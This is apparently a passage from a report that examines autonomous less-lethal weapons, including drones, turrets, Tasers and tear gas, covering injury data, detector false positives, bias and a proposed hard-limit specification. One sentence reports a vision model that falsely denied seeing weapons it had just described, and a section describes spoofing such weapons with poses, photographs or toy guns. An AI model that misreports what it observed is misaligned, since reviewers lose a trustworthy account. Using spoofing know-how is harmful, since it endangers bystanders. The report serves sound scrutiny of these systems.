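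Birdshot also shows why limiting a round's energy is not enough to prevent serious injury. In 1977 a US Army laboratory put the threshold for extensive damage at about 120 joules, based on tests with rubber balls an inch across. A single birdshot pellet leaves the gun with about 8 joules, but it is only 3 millimetres wide. It therefore carries about five times as much energy per square centimetre of cross-section as the rubber ball does at the threshold, and so it penetrates. Indian police treat birdshot as less-lethal beyond 50 metres, a distance at which it can still pierce an eye.

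Delayed treatment can make a survivable injury permanent or fatal. Seven articles in the 2017 review reported that delays had worsened outcomes, though the review does not quantify the effect. Some patients could not get through checkpoints, some feared arrest at a hospital, and some lived far from a surgeon with the right training. Using a drone that arrives well before any officer or medic could also delay treatment.

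### What irritants do

The same research group published a companion review of tear gas and pepper spray, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017). It covers 31 studies with 5,131 injured people, two of whom died. The abstract gives 58 permanent disabilities, but one passage in the text gives 67. Of 9,261 separate injuries, 8.7 percent were severe, meaning they needed professional care.

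The reviewers counted watering eyes and a sore throat as minor injuries, so by this definition an irritant that works as intended injures everyone it reaches. Only the severe injuries are therefore much use for comparing weapons. The definition may also help explain why injury rates differ so much between two studies of arrests in the review. Dutch researchers recorded injuries in 78 of 465 people exposed to pepper spray, while a London study recorded them in 93 of 99 people exposed to police sprays.

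Lethal in Disguise 2's *Chemical Irritants* (2023) covers 119,113 people exposed to irritants, with 14 deaths and 19 permanent disabilities. About 4 percent of the injuries were severe. Nearly 105,000 of the people come from three large databases, such as poison centre records, which contain little beyond deaths and broad categories of injury. The earlier review would be hard to use as a baseline for a trend, because Lethal in Disguise 2 lists its totals as 8,311 injured people and 13 deaths, far more than the published paper reports.

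All 14 deaths in the newer review, 11 in Iraq and three in Syria, came from canisters that struck people in the head. The canisters were probably a heavy military type. A canister fired straight at someone is in effect a large metal impact projectile. In the 2017 review, 27 percent of the 231 injuries from the canisters or shells themselves were severe, compared with 12 percent of injuries from gas and about 7 percent of those from sprays. At least four people lost the sight of an eye and three lost limbs. A system that launches gas therefore needs to control where the canister lands as well as where the gas goes.

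It is unclear whether pepper spray or CS, the common tear gas, is more harmful. In the 2017 review, 28 percent of injuries from CS were severe, compared with 6 percent of those from pepper spray. In the later review, the figures were 10 and 12 percent. The low hospital rate that Petersen and colleagues found for hand-held spray probably doesn't apply to a drone that releases the same chemical over a group.

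### Dose, closed rooms and vulnerable people

The harm from an irritant depends on its concentration and on how long a person breathes it. Lethal in Disguise 2 cites estimates that CS can kill at 140 milligrams per cubic metre over ten minutes, or at 11 milligrams per cubic metre over an hour. Suppose a canister with 100 grams of filling, a tenth of it CS, goes off in a closed living room of 50 cubic metres. If all the CS stays in the air, the concentration is 200 milligrams per cubic metre, which is above the ten-minute figure, and a second canister would double it.

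These estimates come from US emergency guidelines, which allow for unusually sensitive people. The dose expected to kill half of those exposed is at least 18 times higher, so most people in that living room would survive. Outdoors, the centre of a fresh cloud is much denser, at 2,000 to 5,000 milligrams, but people can usually walk out and the wind thins the gas. The danger comes from being unable to leave. A man in Bahrain stopped breathing and died after CS was fired into his home. In a Hong Kong detention centre, where people could not escape the gas, doctors recorded 391 injuries among 184 people.

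Children breathe faster than adults and have smaller bodies, so the same cloud of irritant gives them a larger dose for their size. The studies in the 2017 review include patients as young as three months. Irritants can also be life-threatening for older people and for anyone with asthma or another lung condition, and 23 people in that review were left with lasting asthma or other breathing problems. The reviews do not give separate injury rates for these groups, so the evidence that they face a higher risk comes from physiology and individual cases. Healthy people can also be seriously harmed, and several military trainees needed intensive care after CS training on a humid day followed by hard exercise.

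### A cloud has no single target

Gas from a canister reaches everyone downwind, so selecting a target carefully does little good. Even if software correctly identified a man throwing bricks, the gas would also reach the child behind him and the tenant with an open window. Heyns and others draw from human rights law a duty to judge each person individually, which is almost impossible to meet with gas, whether a person or a machine releases it.

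A frightened crowd can also be more dangerous than the gas. Haar and colleagues left indirect injuries out of their totals but listed four crushes that followed the use of irritants, in South Africa in 2001, in Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014, and at an Egyptian stadium in 2015. At least 89 people died in these crushes, compared with the two deaths in the review's own count. Anyone deciding whether a machine may gas a crowd should probably worry more about whether people can get out safely than about how toxic the gas is.

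### Protests in 2025 and 2026

Recent American protests against immigration enforcement have led to injuries and court rulings. In Portland, Oregon, people held at least 150 protests outside an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) building between June 2025 and February 2026. Some in the crowds threw rocks and bricks, and federal agents repeatedly used tear gas and pepper balls. According to OPB's *Appeals court panel overturns pause on chemical munitions use* (2026), gas seeped into an affordable-housing complex across the junction from the ICE building. Residents described sleeping in gas masks, and some said the chemicals had worsened existing illnesses.

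Protesters and journalists sued, and a district judge barred agents from using these weapons unless someone posed an imminent threat of physical harm. In *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit threw out that order in November by two votes to one. The majority held that agents may use "nonlethal force to clear crowds and restore order" without waiting for such a threat. It described the peaceful plaintiffs as apparently "unfortunate collateral casualties" of efforts to control an unruly crowd.

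The plaintiffs argued that agents were punishing them for protesting, which would violate the First Amendment. The court therefore looked for an intent to retaliate and found none in the record. Whether each use of gas was reasonable force is a separate question. If software had released the gas, retaliation would be even harder to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show that someone behind the system meant to silence them.

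The dissenting judge, Ana de Alba, would have kept one part of the order, a ban on firing munitions at anyone's head, neck or torso unless deadly force was justified. The ban fits the medical evidence, since injuries to those areas caused about three quarters of the deaths in the 2017 projectile review.

The tenants lost a parallel case on the same day. In *REACH Community Development v. USDHS* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution's due-process clause gave them no right to be free of gas that agents use to disperse a disruptive crowd. It did not decide whether the agents' conduct "shocks the conscience", another part of the legal test. Both rulings concern temporary orders, and both lawsuits can continue, but for now the rulings leave bystanders in the western states with little protection from an area weapon. Haar and colleagues recommend a much stricter rule, under which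 police would use irritants only against imminent harm that safer methods cannot deal with.

KESQ's *LA federal judge orders DHS to stop using force against journalists, others* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles ordered the Department of Homeland Security to stop using force to prevent journalists, legal observers and members of the public from documenting immigration operations.

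One of the most serious injuries reported from these protests also happened in Los Angeles. Tucker Collins, an 18-year-old student, lost his right eye on 28 March 2026 while photographing a demonstration outside a federal detention centre. Rahman (2026) reports in *US citizen who lost eye at ‘No Kings’ demo sues Trump admin* that Collins's lawsuit alleges a federal officer hit him with a round from an FN 303, a compressed-air launcher, when he was standing 20 to 30 feet from the fence and had threatened nobody. No court has ruled on these claims. Lethal in Disguise 2 reports two earlier cases of people who permanently lost vision after a pepper ball hit an eye.

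### Uses that nobody counts

In most countries no law requires police to collect data on projectile injuries, and manufacturers don't have to keep records of the injuries their products cause. Lethal in Disguise 2 calls police records of irritant use "haphazard and limited". Hospitals see only some of the injured and can't tell how many shots police fired. Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman (2021), in *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*, describe 14 people who came to one trauma centre within 48 hours during the protests after George Floyd's death. Those 14 might have been most of the people hit nearby or a small fraction of them.

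The injury record leaves out people who were hit but not hurt, which makes the weapons look more dangerous than they are. It also leaves out injured people who avoided hospital, which makes the weapons look safer. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a seller who claims that a machine would injure fewer people per shot than officers do has no reliable injury rate for officers to compare it with.

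There is even less evidence on weapons fired by drones and other robotic systems. When Physicians for Human Rights published its 2023 review, it knew of no forces other than Israel's using drones to fire crowd-control weapons. A drone or turret could log every shot automatically, which would supply the missing count of uses, but someone would still have to find out what happened to the people hit or exposed. This is especially difficult with irritants, because no known blood or tissue test can show afterwards whether a person breathed the gas.

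## What improves and what fails when a machine decides

Even without a reliable injury rate for officers, we can ask which of the separate decisions software would plausibly make better than an officer.

### The case for automation

The first argument for letting a machine decide is that its aim doesn't shake. This matters because where an impact projectile lands largely determines whether it bruises a thigh or blinds an eye. The Israeli army told the Los Angeles Times that its West Bank turrets reduce "the likelihood of inaccurate fire" and help soldiers avoid hitting bystanders. The maker's chief executive said that casualties fall when soldiers stand further from the violence. Paul Scharre similarly thought that automated systems might reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions.

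These claims are plausible, but there is almost no published evidence for them. Neither the army nor the company gave the newspaper any injury figures. The best support is indirect and comes from the research in Lethal in Disguise 2 on how stress reduces a human shooter's accuracy. A fair test would compare where on the body rounds from the turrets and rounds from soldiers' hand-held launchers land. The army could probably run that test, since the turrets have cameras.

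A frightened or angry officer may fire too early or too often, and software feels neither emotion. Human Rights Watch accepts this, but points out that software also lacks the "natural inhibition of humans not to kill or hurt fellow human beings". It is unclear how much that inhibition protects people from less-lethal weapons. The inhibition is presumably weaker when the shooter expects the target to recover, and it did not stop officers from shocking Ronald Armstrong five times.

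Software can also apply a limit every time. An officer may forget a rule against firing at anyone closer than ten metres, but software connected to a rangefinder will reliably block the shot. This works for things a sensor measures directly, such as distance or the length of a shock. It works much less well for a rule like "fire only at an imminent threat", because the software must first classify the person, and it applies the rule even if that classification is wrong.

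A limit is even weaker if designers write it as an instruction to a language model. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a vision model whose prompt told it to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. The model ended 91 percent of its descriptions with a sentence denying that any were visible, sometimes right after describing a gun. With a more neutral prompt, only 6 percent of descriptions contained a denial of any kind.

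Finally, a machine has no life to defend, so police who send one should need less force and have more time to wait.

Most of these advantages don't require software to decide when to fire. A remote-controlled turret aims just as steadily. The rangefinder can block a shot that a human has ordered, and an operator in another building is in no danger and has less reason to be afraid. Autonomy mainly adds speed and reduces staffing, since one person can switch on 50 cameras but can't watch them all. Speed could matter a great deal in a school shooting, but it would do little for the man in the bus shelter, who needed more time.

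### Why the injury rates don't carry over

A seller might argue that a Taser seriously injures about one person in 400, as Bozeman's 2009 study found, and that the same Taser fired by software would do the same. The trouble is that the number of people a weapon injures depends on three quantities multiplied together:

injuries = encounters × share of encounters in which someone fires × share of those people who are injured

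Field studies estimate only the last of these, and only for people whom officers chose to shoot. A machine could change all three.

Officers mostly shoot people who are fighting, fleeing or refusing to obey. A machine that fires at unfamiliar faces or gun-shaped objects would hit a different group, with more children and more people who have done nothing. The injury rate per person hit might fall, because a healthy student standing on grass is less likely to be harmed than a man with cocaine in his blood after a struggle, but that would hardly be an improvement. The rate could also rise, because a person who doesn't expect the shot may be standing where a fall is dangerous, such as at the top of a staircase.

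Officers also often draw and aim a weapon without firing, because the person gives up or the officer reconsiders. Rates based on people hit leave out these encounters, along with whatever prevented the shot, which might have been a colleague's joke or the sight of a hospital wristband. The injury record starts when officers fire, so an engineer can't learn from it how they avoid firing.

After using force, officers handcuff the person, pull out the darts and call an ambulance. Somebody sprayed by an unattended camera may stumble half-blind into traffic, and somebody who falls and hits their head may lie there until a passer-by notices. The danger of being pinned face down would shrink, though, because no officers would be there to do it. The net effect is hard to guess, and the injury studies can't settle it because officers were present in practically every case.

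To predict how many people a machine would hurt, a buyer needs data on the machine itself, starting with how often it targets the wrong person.

### Ten innocent people for each dangerous one

Because dangerous people are rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly harmless people. In the earlier example, ten of 100,000 people were threats. If a camera in a railway station scanned that many people with software that catches 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 110 people, of whom about 100 would be harmless. If the camera controlled an electroshock weapon, it would shock roughly ten harmless people for each dangerous one.

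The next table shows what happens when one thing in the example changes.

| Version of the example | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmless share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 100 | 91% |
| Software catches every threat | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| False-positive rate of 0.001% | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Original software, but one person in 20 is a threat | 4,750 | 95 | 2% |

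Catching more threats barely helps, because harmless people far outnumber threats and nearly all the mistakes involve flagging them. A better model has to reduce these false positives, and it would have to reduce them by a factor of 100 before nine in ten of the people it flagged were real threats.

The last row shows that the same software does very well when few people are left to scan, as in a building that police have almost emptied. This is a reason to have a human switch such a system on for a particular emergency rather than leave it scanning a corridor all year. A student who walks past cameras ten times a day for 180 school days makes 1,800 passes, and at an error rate of 0.1 percent per pass, the software would wrongly flag that student about twice a year.

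Developers' tests can make this problem hard to see. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that 94.3 percent of its weapon detector's detections were correct (precision) and that the detector found 90.2 percent of the weapons (recall). But only 444 of the 2,191 test images had no weapon in them. If each of the others contained one weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections, and precision and recall don't measure how many of those were in weapon-free images. If a tenth of them were, the false-positive rate would be about 2 percent, and at the station the detector would flag about 2,000 harmless people.

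The developers also apply a stricter confidence filter and require the same detection in several video frames before the system raises an alarm. This should remove momentary errors, but it won't remove errors that persist across frames, such as mistaking an umbrella for a rifle because of its shape.

### Objects taken for weapons

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., he was flagged by Omnilert software that searches the school system's camera footage for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025) states that safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

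The students have since sued. Their complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), alleges that eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem". No court has ruled on the complaint, but Allen described the kneeling and the handcuffs within days of the incident (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

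The state's inspector general for education found that the bag alone had not set off the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the software responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. If it did, the number can't have been the chance that Allen had a gun, as most people would assume. A score of this kind may show how closely an image resembles the guns in the training data, whereas the chance that a student really has a gun depends on how many students carry one.

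Omnilert's monitoring staff and systems filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 warranted that call. Some of the rest were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far in treating nearly all of them as false positives.

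Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed. That is a fair defence of software that feeds human reviewers, because such software should err towards flagging too much, but it would not be a defence if the software controlled a pepper-spray launcher. The staff needed up to two minutes to clear Allen, and a weapon with PaintCam Eve's five-second countdown would have fired long before that.

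Seven weeks later, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after AI software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) reports that the software, made by ZeroEyes, flagged a student in camouflage who was holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer searched classrooms for a gunman. Human reviewers had looked at this alert too, and Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) notes that they confirmed it. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) described a school that switched off a detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, so the product was still in development.

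Better models should reduce these errors considerably. The baseline detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms, but it was trained on only 400 images, and a model with far more training would probably recognise both. But no model can tell a good replica from a real gun by its looks, or identify an object that fills only a few pixels. Even a correctly identified weapon isn't always a threat. A cook may carry a knife out to a delivery van, and Human Rights Watch notes that protesters sometimes carry mock weapons, helmets or gas masks as part of their message.

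Detectors also miss real weapons. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but did not spot the handgun before the attacker fired. The complaint cites limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility. Better software might cope with poor lighting, but it would not detect a gun under a coat or help at an entrance that nobody is screening. Education Week (2026) describes a Dallas student who wounded four people after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

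### Who did what to whom

Software that judges a threat has to follow the encounter as well as spot weapons, and spotting weapons is probably the easier part. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems, including three general models released in 2026, on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras. The systems had to list events such as handcuffing, restraint and Taser use, transcribe the speech and identify who was speaking.

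In 13.6 percent of cases, even the best system, which the researchers built, reported events that the recording did not support. The figure was 14.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.5 percent for the weakest model. The systems missed between 27.7 and 47.6 percent of utterances or attributed them to the wrong kind of speaker. Such a mistake could decide whether a weapon is used on someone, for example if the software attributed shouted threats to a man standing quietly next to the person shouting.

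The systems performed worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, the conditions in which police are perhaps most likely to want a crowd-control machine. The best system's score for detecting events was 49.7 out of 100 on these recordings, compared with 63.1 overall. Only three recordings were of this type, and the whole set lasted 118 minutes and leaned towards severe, heavily publicised incidents. The researchers also counted partly supported and duplicate events as unsupported, so the headline figures overstate how many events the systems invented.

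Newer models would probably score higher. But these systems took between 24 and 39 seconds to process each minute of video, after the event. A drone has to decide in a fraction of a second and must either carry its computer or rely on a radio link, so its designers may well choose a smaller and less accurate model than the best available.

Some errors come from the definition a model is given. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, the software marked 715 lines of speech as threats when the definition of a threat included giving orders, and 129 when the researchers limited it to threats of violence. Many of the extra lines were ordinary commands in film dialogue. Police encounters are also full of orders, most of them shouted by the police, and a more capable model given the loose definition would mark these as threats even more reliably.

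### Illness, pregnancy and warnings nobody understands

The same shot is more dangerous for some people than for others, so the software would have to notice a child, a pregnancy or an illness. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision models on 1,505 photographs of faces. The questions included healthcare ones, such as whether the person was sick, in pain or in urgent need of care. The right answer to these was "cannot tell", because a face alone doesn't provide enough information. The models answered 56.5 percent of the healthcare questions correctly on average, ranging from 4.4 percent for Llama 3.2 Vision to 98.5 percent for Ovis2.5.

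That spread suggests that developers can train a model to answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing, but that answer protects nobody until someone decides what the weapon should do in response. An ordinary camera can't detect an early pregnancy, a weak heart or an implanted defibrillator. Software that must rule these out before firing will never fire, while software that may fire without ruling them out will sometimes shock a pregnant woman. Officers can't see these conditions either, but they can ask, and a relative can shout to them. Age is more visible, and better models should judge it more accurately. *FairLens* offers no evidence of this for children or the very old, because all the faces belonged to people between 25 and 65.

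A warning protects only those who can hear it, understand it and act on it. Better software could repeat the warning in several languages and add text or lights, which would help tourists and many deaf people. It would do much less for someone with dementia or someone having a seizure. The person may also try to answer, for example by shouting that they can't move their legs, and the system would have to recognize those words through the kind of noise that the models in Mustafa and Husain's test had difficulty with. Any system that counts the lack of a response as a refusal will injure some people who are unable to comply, however well it recognizes speech.

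### The repeated-shock loop

After shocking someone, an officer or a machine must judge the effect and decide whether to shock them again. Software could make an error here that leads to repeated shocks. When the current stops, a man ordered by loudspeaker to lie still may roll over, clutch at the darts or try to sit up. If the software classes this movement as resistance, it shocks him again, and the new shock produces more movement.

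The risk grows quickly with the error rate. Suppose that after every shock there is a fixed chance p that the software wrongly detects resistance and shocks the person again. The average number of shocks is then 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 when p is 20 percent and five, or 25 seconds of current, when p is 80 percent. At 80 percent, about one person in three receives six or more shocks. The real pattern would probably be worse because the errors aren't independent. For example, someone having an epileptic seizure would appear to be resisting after every shock.

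A score that works well for alerting a guard could trigger a weapon at the wrong time. *MoG-VLM* (2026), a surveillance model, scores how abnormal each frame of a video looks. In one clip of an assault, the score stayed high after the attack had ended, while the victim lay on the ground. The developers count this as a strength, and it is one for a system that alerts a guard, since the victim needs help. But using the same score to trigger a weapon would lead to more force when no one was attacking anybody.

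Engineers can easily make the software ignore all movement during the shock, because the device registers when its current is flowing. They could also train it on footage of people who have just been shocked. It will still be difficult to tell whether a man is writhing in pain or trying to get up and run, and sometimes he is doing both. Officers find this hard too, but they can end the cycle by handcuffing him, which a drone can't do.

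### Unequal errors

*FairLens* also included nine questions about law enforcement, such as whether the person in the photograph posed a security threat and whether anything might justify police force. On average, the models answered 60 percent of them correctly. GPT-5.2 did best, at 86.4 percent, while Llama 3.2 Vision scored 7 percent. Averaged across the models, the rate of adverse answers to the legal questions differed by only about two percentage points between racial groups.

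A gap of less than one percentage point can still mean very unequal treatment. In the healthcare questions, one model attached unfavourable labels to 0.9 percent of Black faces and 0.1 percent of Asian faces, a ninefold difference. If a weapon's false-positive rates differed in that way, it would wrongly shoot 90 in every 10,000 people in one group and 10 in every 10,000 in the other. Equal rates aren't reassuring on their own. Llama 3.2 Vision treated groups almost identically when it assigned people roles and statuses, because it assigned them to nearly everybody when it should have declined to answer.

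The direction of bias can be hard to predict. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven language models pairs of emergency calls that differed only in whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. The description made no measurable difference in three of the five scenarios. When the suspect was a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, five of the models recommended a somewhat stronger response in English if he was described as Black. Seven recommended a weaker response to that description when the caller was being followed home at night. Testing only the bar scenario would therefore have given a misleading picture of the models as a whole. These were text models, and a camera system could behave differently.

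Maryland's inspector general concluded that Omnilert had shown no bias against Allen, who is Black, because the software doesn't consider race or gender. This reasoning is weak because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with one group, for instance if the cameras capture dark objects poorly against dark skin. Checking for this would require comparing the number of false alerts per student in each group. Allen's grandfather suggested that the principal might not have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the detector would show.

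Better training data would probably narrow the gaps in error rates, but it can't change where people install the machines. Even with a flawless recognition system, the residents of Al Arub would still live beneath the turrets and most Israelis would not.

### Hacking and spoofing

Issa Amro feared that someone might hack the guns in Hebron, and hacking was also one of the Axon ethics board's worries about the Taser drone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Neither is reported to have pointed to an actual attack, so the risk is an inference from how the machines work, though a reasonable one. Someone who finds a flaw in a networked weapon may be able to fire it from another country, along with every other unit that runs the same software, whereas a stranger who wants to misuse an officer's Taser has to take it from the officer's belt.

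Autonomy changes the risk of outside interference more than it increases it. A remote-controlled drone depends on its radio link, which an attacker can try to jam or take over. An autonomous drone can operate without the link, but then its owner can't call it off by radio. How well a weapon resists intruders depends on its security engineering, which a better vision model doesn't improve.

Spoofing is more specific to machines that choose their own targets, and it takes no computer skills. The student in Oviedo may have meant nothing by the way he held his clarinet, but if the school's cameras had controlled pepper spray, other students would soon have learned which pose triggered it and tried it on each other. A visitor might get past PaintCam Eve by holding up a photograph of the owner. Better models would detect crude tricks like these, but they would struggle with somebody who hands a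 child a realistic toy gun, because the software would be identifying the toy as a gun, as designed.

### When force becomes easy

A less harmful way of using force can still cause more harm if people use it more. If officers fire in 100 of 1,000 encounters and seriously injure one person, a machine that is half as dangerous per shot but fires in 400 of those encounters would seriously injure two. A machine that halves the injury rate per shot causes more injuries overall if it fires more than twice as often.

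There are good reasons to expect force to be used more often when a machine decides. An officer has to travel to the scene, run some risk and look at the person, while a machine is already there and removes all of those burdens. EFF argues that the school drones help to "normalize armed drones as a solution to other policing problems". The evidence so far is thin. Residents' accounts of almost nightly gas at Al Arub are consistent with an increase, but they can't confirm one without a count of how often soldiers fired gas by hand before the turrets arrived.

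Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology cited by Human Rights Watch, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep people from protesting even if a government hardly ever carried it out. A log showing few shots and no injuries therefore wouldn't necessarily be good news, because people might have been too afraid to protest.

Better models wouldn't prevent this growth and might well encourage it, because lower error rates make it easier for a police chief or school board to justify buying more machines and leaving them on longer. If the false-positive rate halves while the number of people scanned triples, the machines hit 50 percent more harmless people.

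## Writing the specification: target, range, dose and surroundings

Designers can't yet make software assess threats reliably, but they can set hard limits that stop it from firing where a shot would do the most damage. A hard limit is a condition under which the system must not fire, whatever else it has computed. If a hard limit rules out shocks on staircases, the system won't shock anyone on a staircase, even if it has misidentified an umbrella as a rifle.

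Dazzling weapons use lasers or bright lights, often against drivers. UN Human Rights already wants their makers to build in a safeguard against blinding people, such as a rangefinder or an automatic cut-off.

### From a warning to a limit

Most safety rules for less-lethal weapons are written for people who can interpret them. UN Human Rights says, for example, that police should not use electroshock weapons on people in elevated positions. An engineer has to define "elevated" as a measurable quantity, set a threshold and choose a sensor. The rule could be that the machine must not fire if the ground within two metres of the person's feet drops by more than 30 centimetres. That covers balconies, walls and most staircases, but not an ordinary kerb. If the depth camera can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the software should use a threshold of 25 centimetres. A tester can then stand a dummy on a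 35-centimetre platform and check that the weapon stays locked.

These numbers are only illustrations, and people with medical knowledge should choose the real ones. No height limit would prevent every serious injury, since a fall from standing height onto concrete can injure the brain.

Some warnings would make poor hard limits. *TASER Handheld CEW Warnings, Instructions, and Information* (2013), from TASER International (now Axon), advises against shocking people who could fall on a sharp object, such as a knife they are holding. Taken literally, that would protect the man in the bus shelter, but also many of the people police buy Tasers to stop. The company softens the advice with "when practicable" and an exception for situations that justify a higher risk. An officer can use judgment to apply these qualifications, but they are too vague for a tester to check whether an autonomous system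 has followed them.

A reasonable way to choose between setting a hard limit and weighing harm against threat is to check how often the danger coincides with the reason for firing. People who threaten others often hold knives but are rarely on ladders. A ban on firing at people on ladders would therefore rule out few justified shots, while the system has to include the danger from a knife when it weighs harm against threat.

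### The limits

The table below sets limits that address the main causes of injury. Most of them come from UN Human Rights, though it usually words them as advice. The 15-second total comes from the *2011 Electronic Control Weapon Guidelines* (2011), published for police by the COPS Office, a branch of the US Justice Department. The gap between darts comes from Axon's *TASER 10 User Manual* (2026). The limits on movement and medical cover are additions that follow from the injury record.

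| Harm | Hard limit | What the machine must sense | What it does if it cannot sense it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain on the heart, breathing and muscles | Current stops after 5 seconds; no more than 15 seconds in total for one person | Time with the current on, from every device present | Counts all the time as delivered to one person, then locks |
| Fall from a height | No shock near a drop | Ground level around the person's feet | Does not fire |
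| Burns | No shock near fuel, flammable vapour or solvent-based spray | Vapour around the person; sprays already used | Does not fire |
| Disturbed heart rhythm; dart in the eye, neck or groin | Aim at the lower torso or legs from the front, or the back from behind, clear of the neck | Which way the person faces; position of head, chest and groin | Does not fire |
| Pain without incapacitation | Fire only where the darts should land at least 30 centimetres apart | Distance; type of cartridge | Does not fire |
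| Ruptured organ or broken skin | No projectile below the minimum range for that round | Distance to the nearest person in the line of fire | Does not fire |
| Blow to the head or eye | Rounds land within a 10-centimetre circle, aimed at the legs; caps on range and movement | Distance, posture and speed; anyone close to the line of fire | Does not fire |
| Several blows before anyone judges the first | One projectile at a time, never automatic fire | Rounds fired; effect of the last one | Locks after one round |
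| Suffocation | No irritant in a closed space without ventilation and a usable exit | Size of the space, airflow, open exits | Treats the space as closed and releases nothing |
| Blow from a gas canister | No canister launched at a person or dropped on one | Where the canister will land; who is there | Does not launch |
| Injury left untreated | No force unless someone can give medical aid quickly | Confirmation from a responder | Does not fire |

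Other limits concern only the ammunition, so the machine can check them when someone loads the weapon. UN Human Rights says police should never fire metal pellets from shotguns and that rounds releasing several projectiles generally can't meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. A sensor that identifies the magazine could block both. Axon's TASER 10 already detects whether its magazine is meant for duty or training.

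A machine that defaults to not firing will do nothing if fog blocks its sensors while somebody attacks a passenger. That is tolerable if officers are also on their way, because the passenger is no worse off than without the machine. It is harder to accept if an institution has cut its guards because it owns the machine, and such an institution will be tempted to loosen the limits.

### Fifteen seconds of current

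Several US bodies use 15 seconds as a threshold for electroshock weapons, but they define it differently. The COPS Office tells officers to give one five-second shock and then reassess. It warns that more than 15 seconds in total, whether continuous or repeated, may increase the risk of death or serious injury. In *Final Findings From the Expert Panel* (2011), medical experts advised no more than 15 seconds "at a time", with as few shocks as possible. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's model policy allows at most three five-second shocks. The LAPD's *Electronic Control Device TASER 7* (2025) has no fixed total, but it sets each shock at five seconds and requires officers to justify every further one.

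Under the expert panel's wording, a machine could shock someone for 15 seconds, pause, and shock them for 15 more. A specification should therefore limit the total shock time as well as the length of each shock.

The 15-second limit seems to reflect how long most tests lasted more than a known threshold of danger. TASER International wrote in 2013 that most laboratory tests on people had not gone beyond 15 seconds, and none beyond 45. A company that wants to raise the cap for its drones could fairly say that nobody has shown that harm begins after 15 seconds. But those tests mostly used healthy volunteers, so the evidence doesn't cover even 15 seconds for many of the people police shock.

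None of the three settings that police agencies can choose on the TASER 10 enforces the cap. "Hard Stop" ends the current after five seconds whatever the user does with the trigger. "Switch Override" lets the user continue by holding a switch, and "Disabled" by holding either the switch or the trigger. Even under Hard Stop, the user can start another shock by releasing the trigger and pressing the switch. An officer has to do that deliberately, while software only has to issue one more command. The total therefore needs its own counter, preferably in a part of the weapon that the targeting software can't change.

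That counter has to cover additional darts, pulse rate and shocks from other drones, as well as repeated shocks. The TASER 10 holds ten darts, and Axon warns that every further dart brings another five seconds of current. If those seconds are cumulative, firing all ten darts into one person would mean 45 seconds of current. The weapon also sends 22 pulses a second through two connected darts but 44 a second once three or more connect, so a person could receive twice as many pulses within the same limit in seconds. And if two drones each keep their own count, one person could receive 30 seconds of current without either drone exceeding its limit.

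The COPS Office notes that the time a device records may differ from the time a person received current, for example because a wire broke. The safe choice is to count all the recorded time as exposure.

Pressing the TASER 10's switch upwards produces a warning with light and sound before the weapon fires its first dart, but turns the current back on after that. An engineer who connects a "warn" command to the switch without accounting for this change would build a machine that can shock people it is supposed to warn.

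### Range and the gap between darts

When a weapon fires two darts at once, the angle between them determines a minimum range. Los Angeles police carry two cartridges for the TASER 7. The darts separate at 12 degrees in the cartridge for 4 to 12 feet (about 1.2 to 3.7 metres) and at 3.5 degrees in the one for 12 to 22 feet (3.7 to 6.7 metres). The gap at impact is roughly the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, so it reaches 30 centimetres at 1.4 metres with the wider-angle cartridge and at 4.9 metres with the narrower one.

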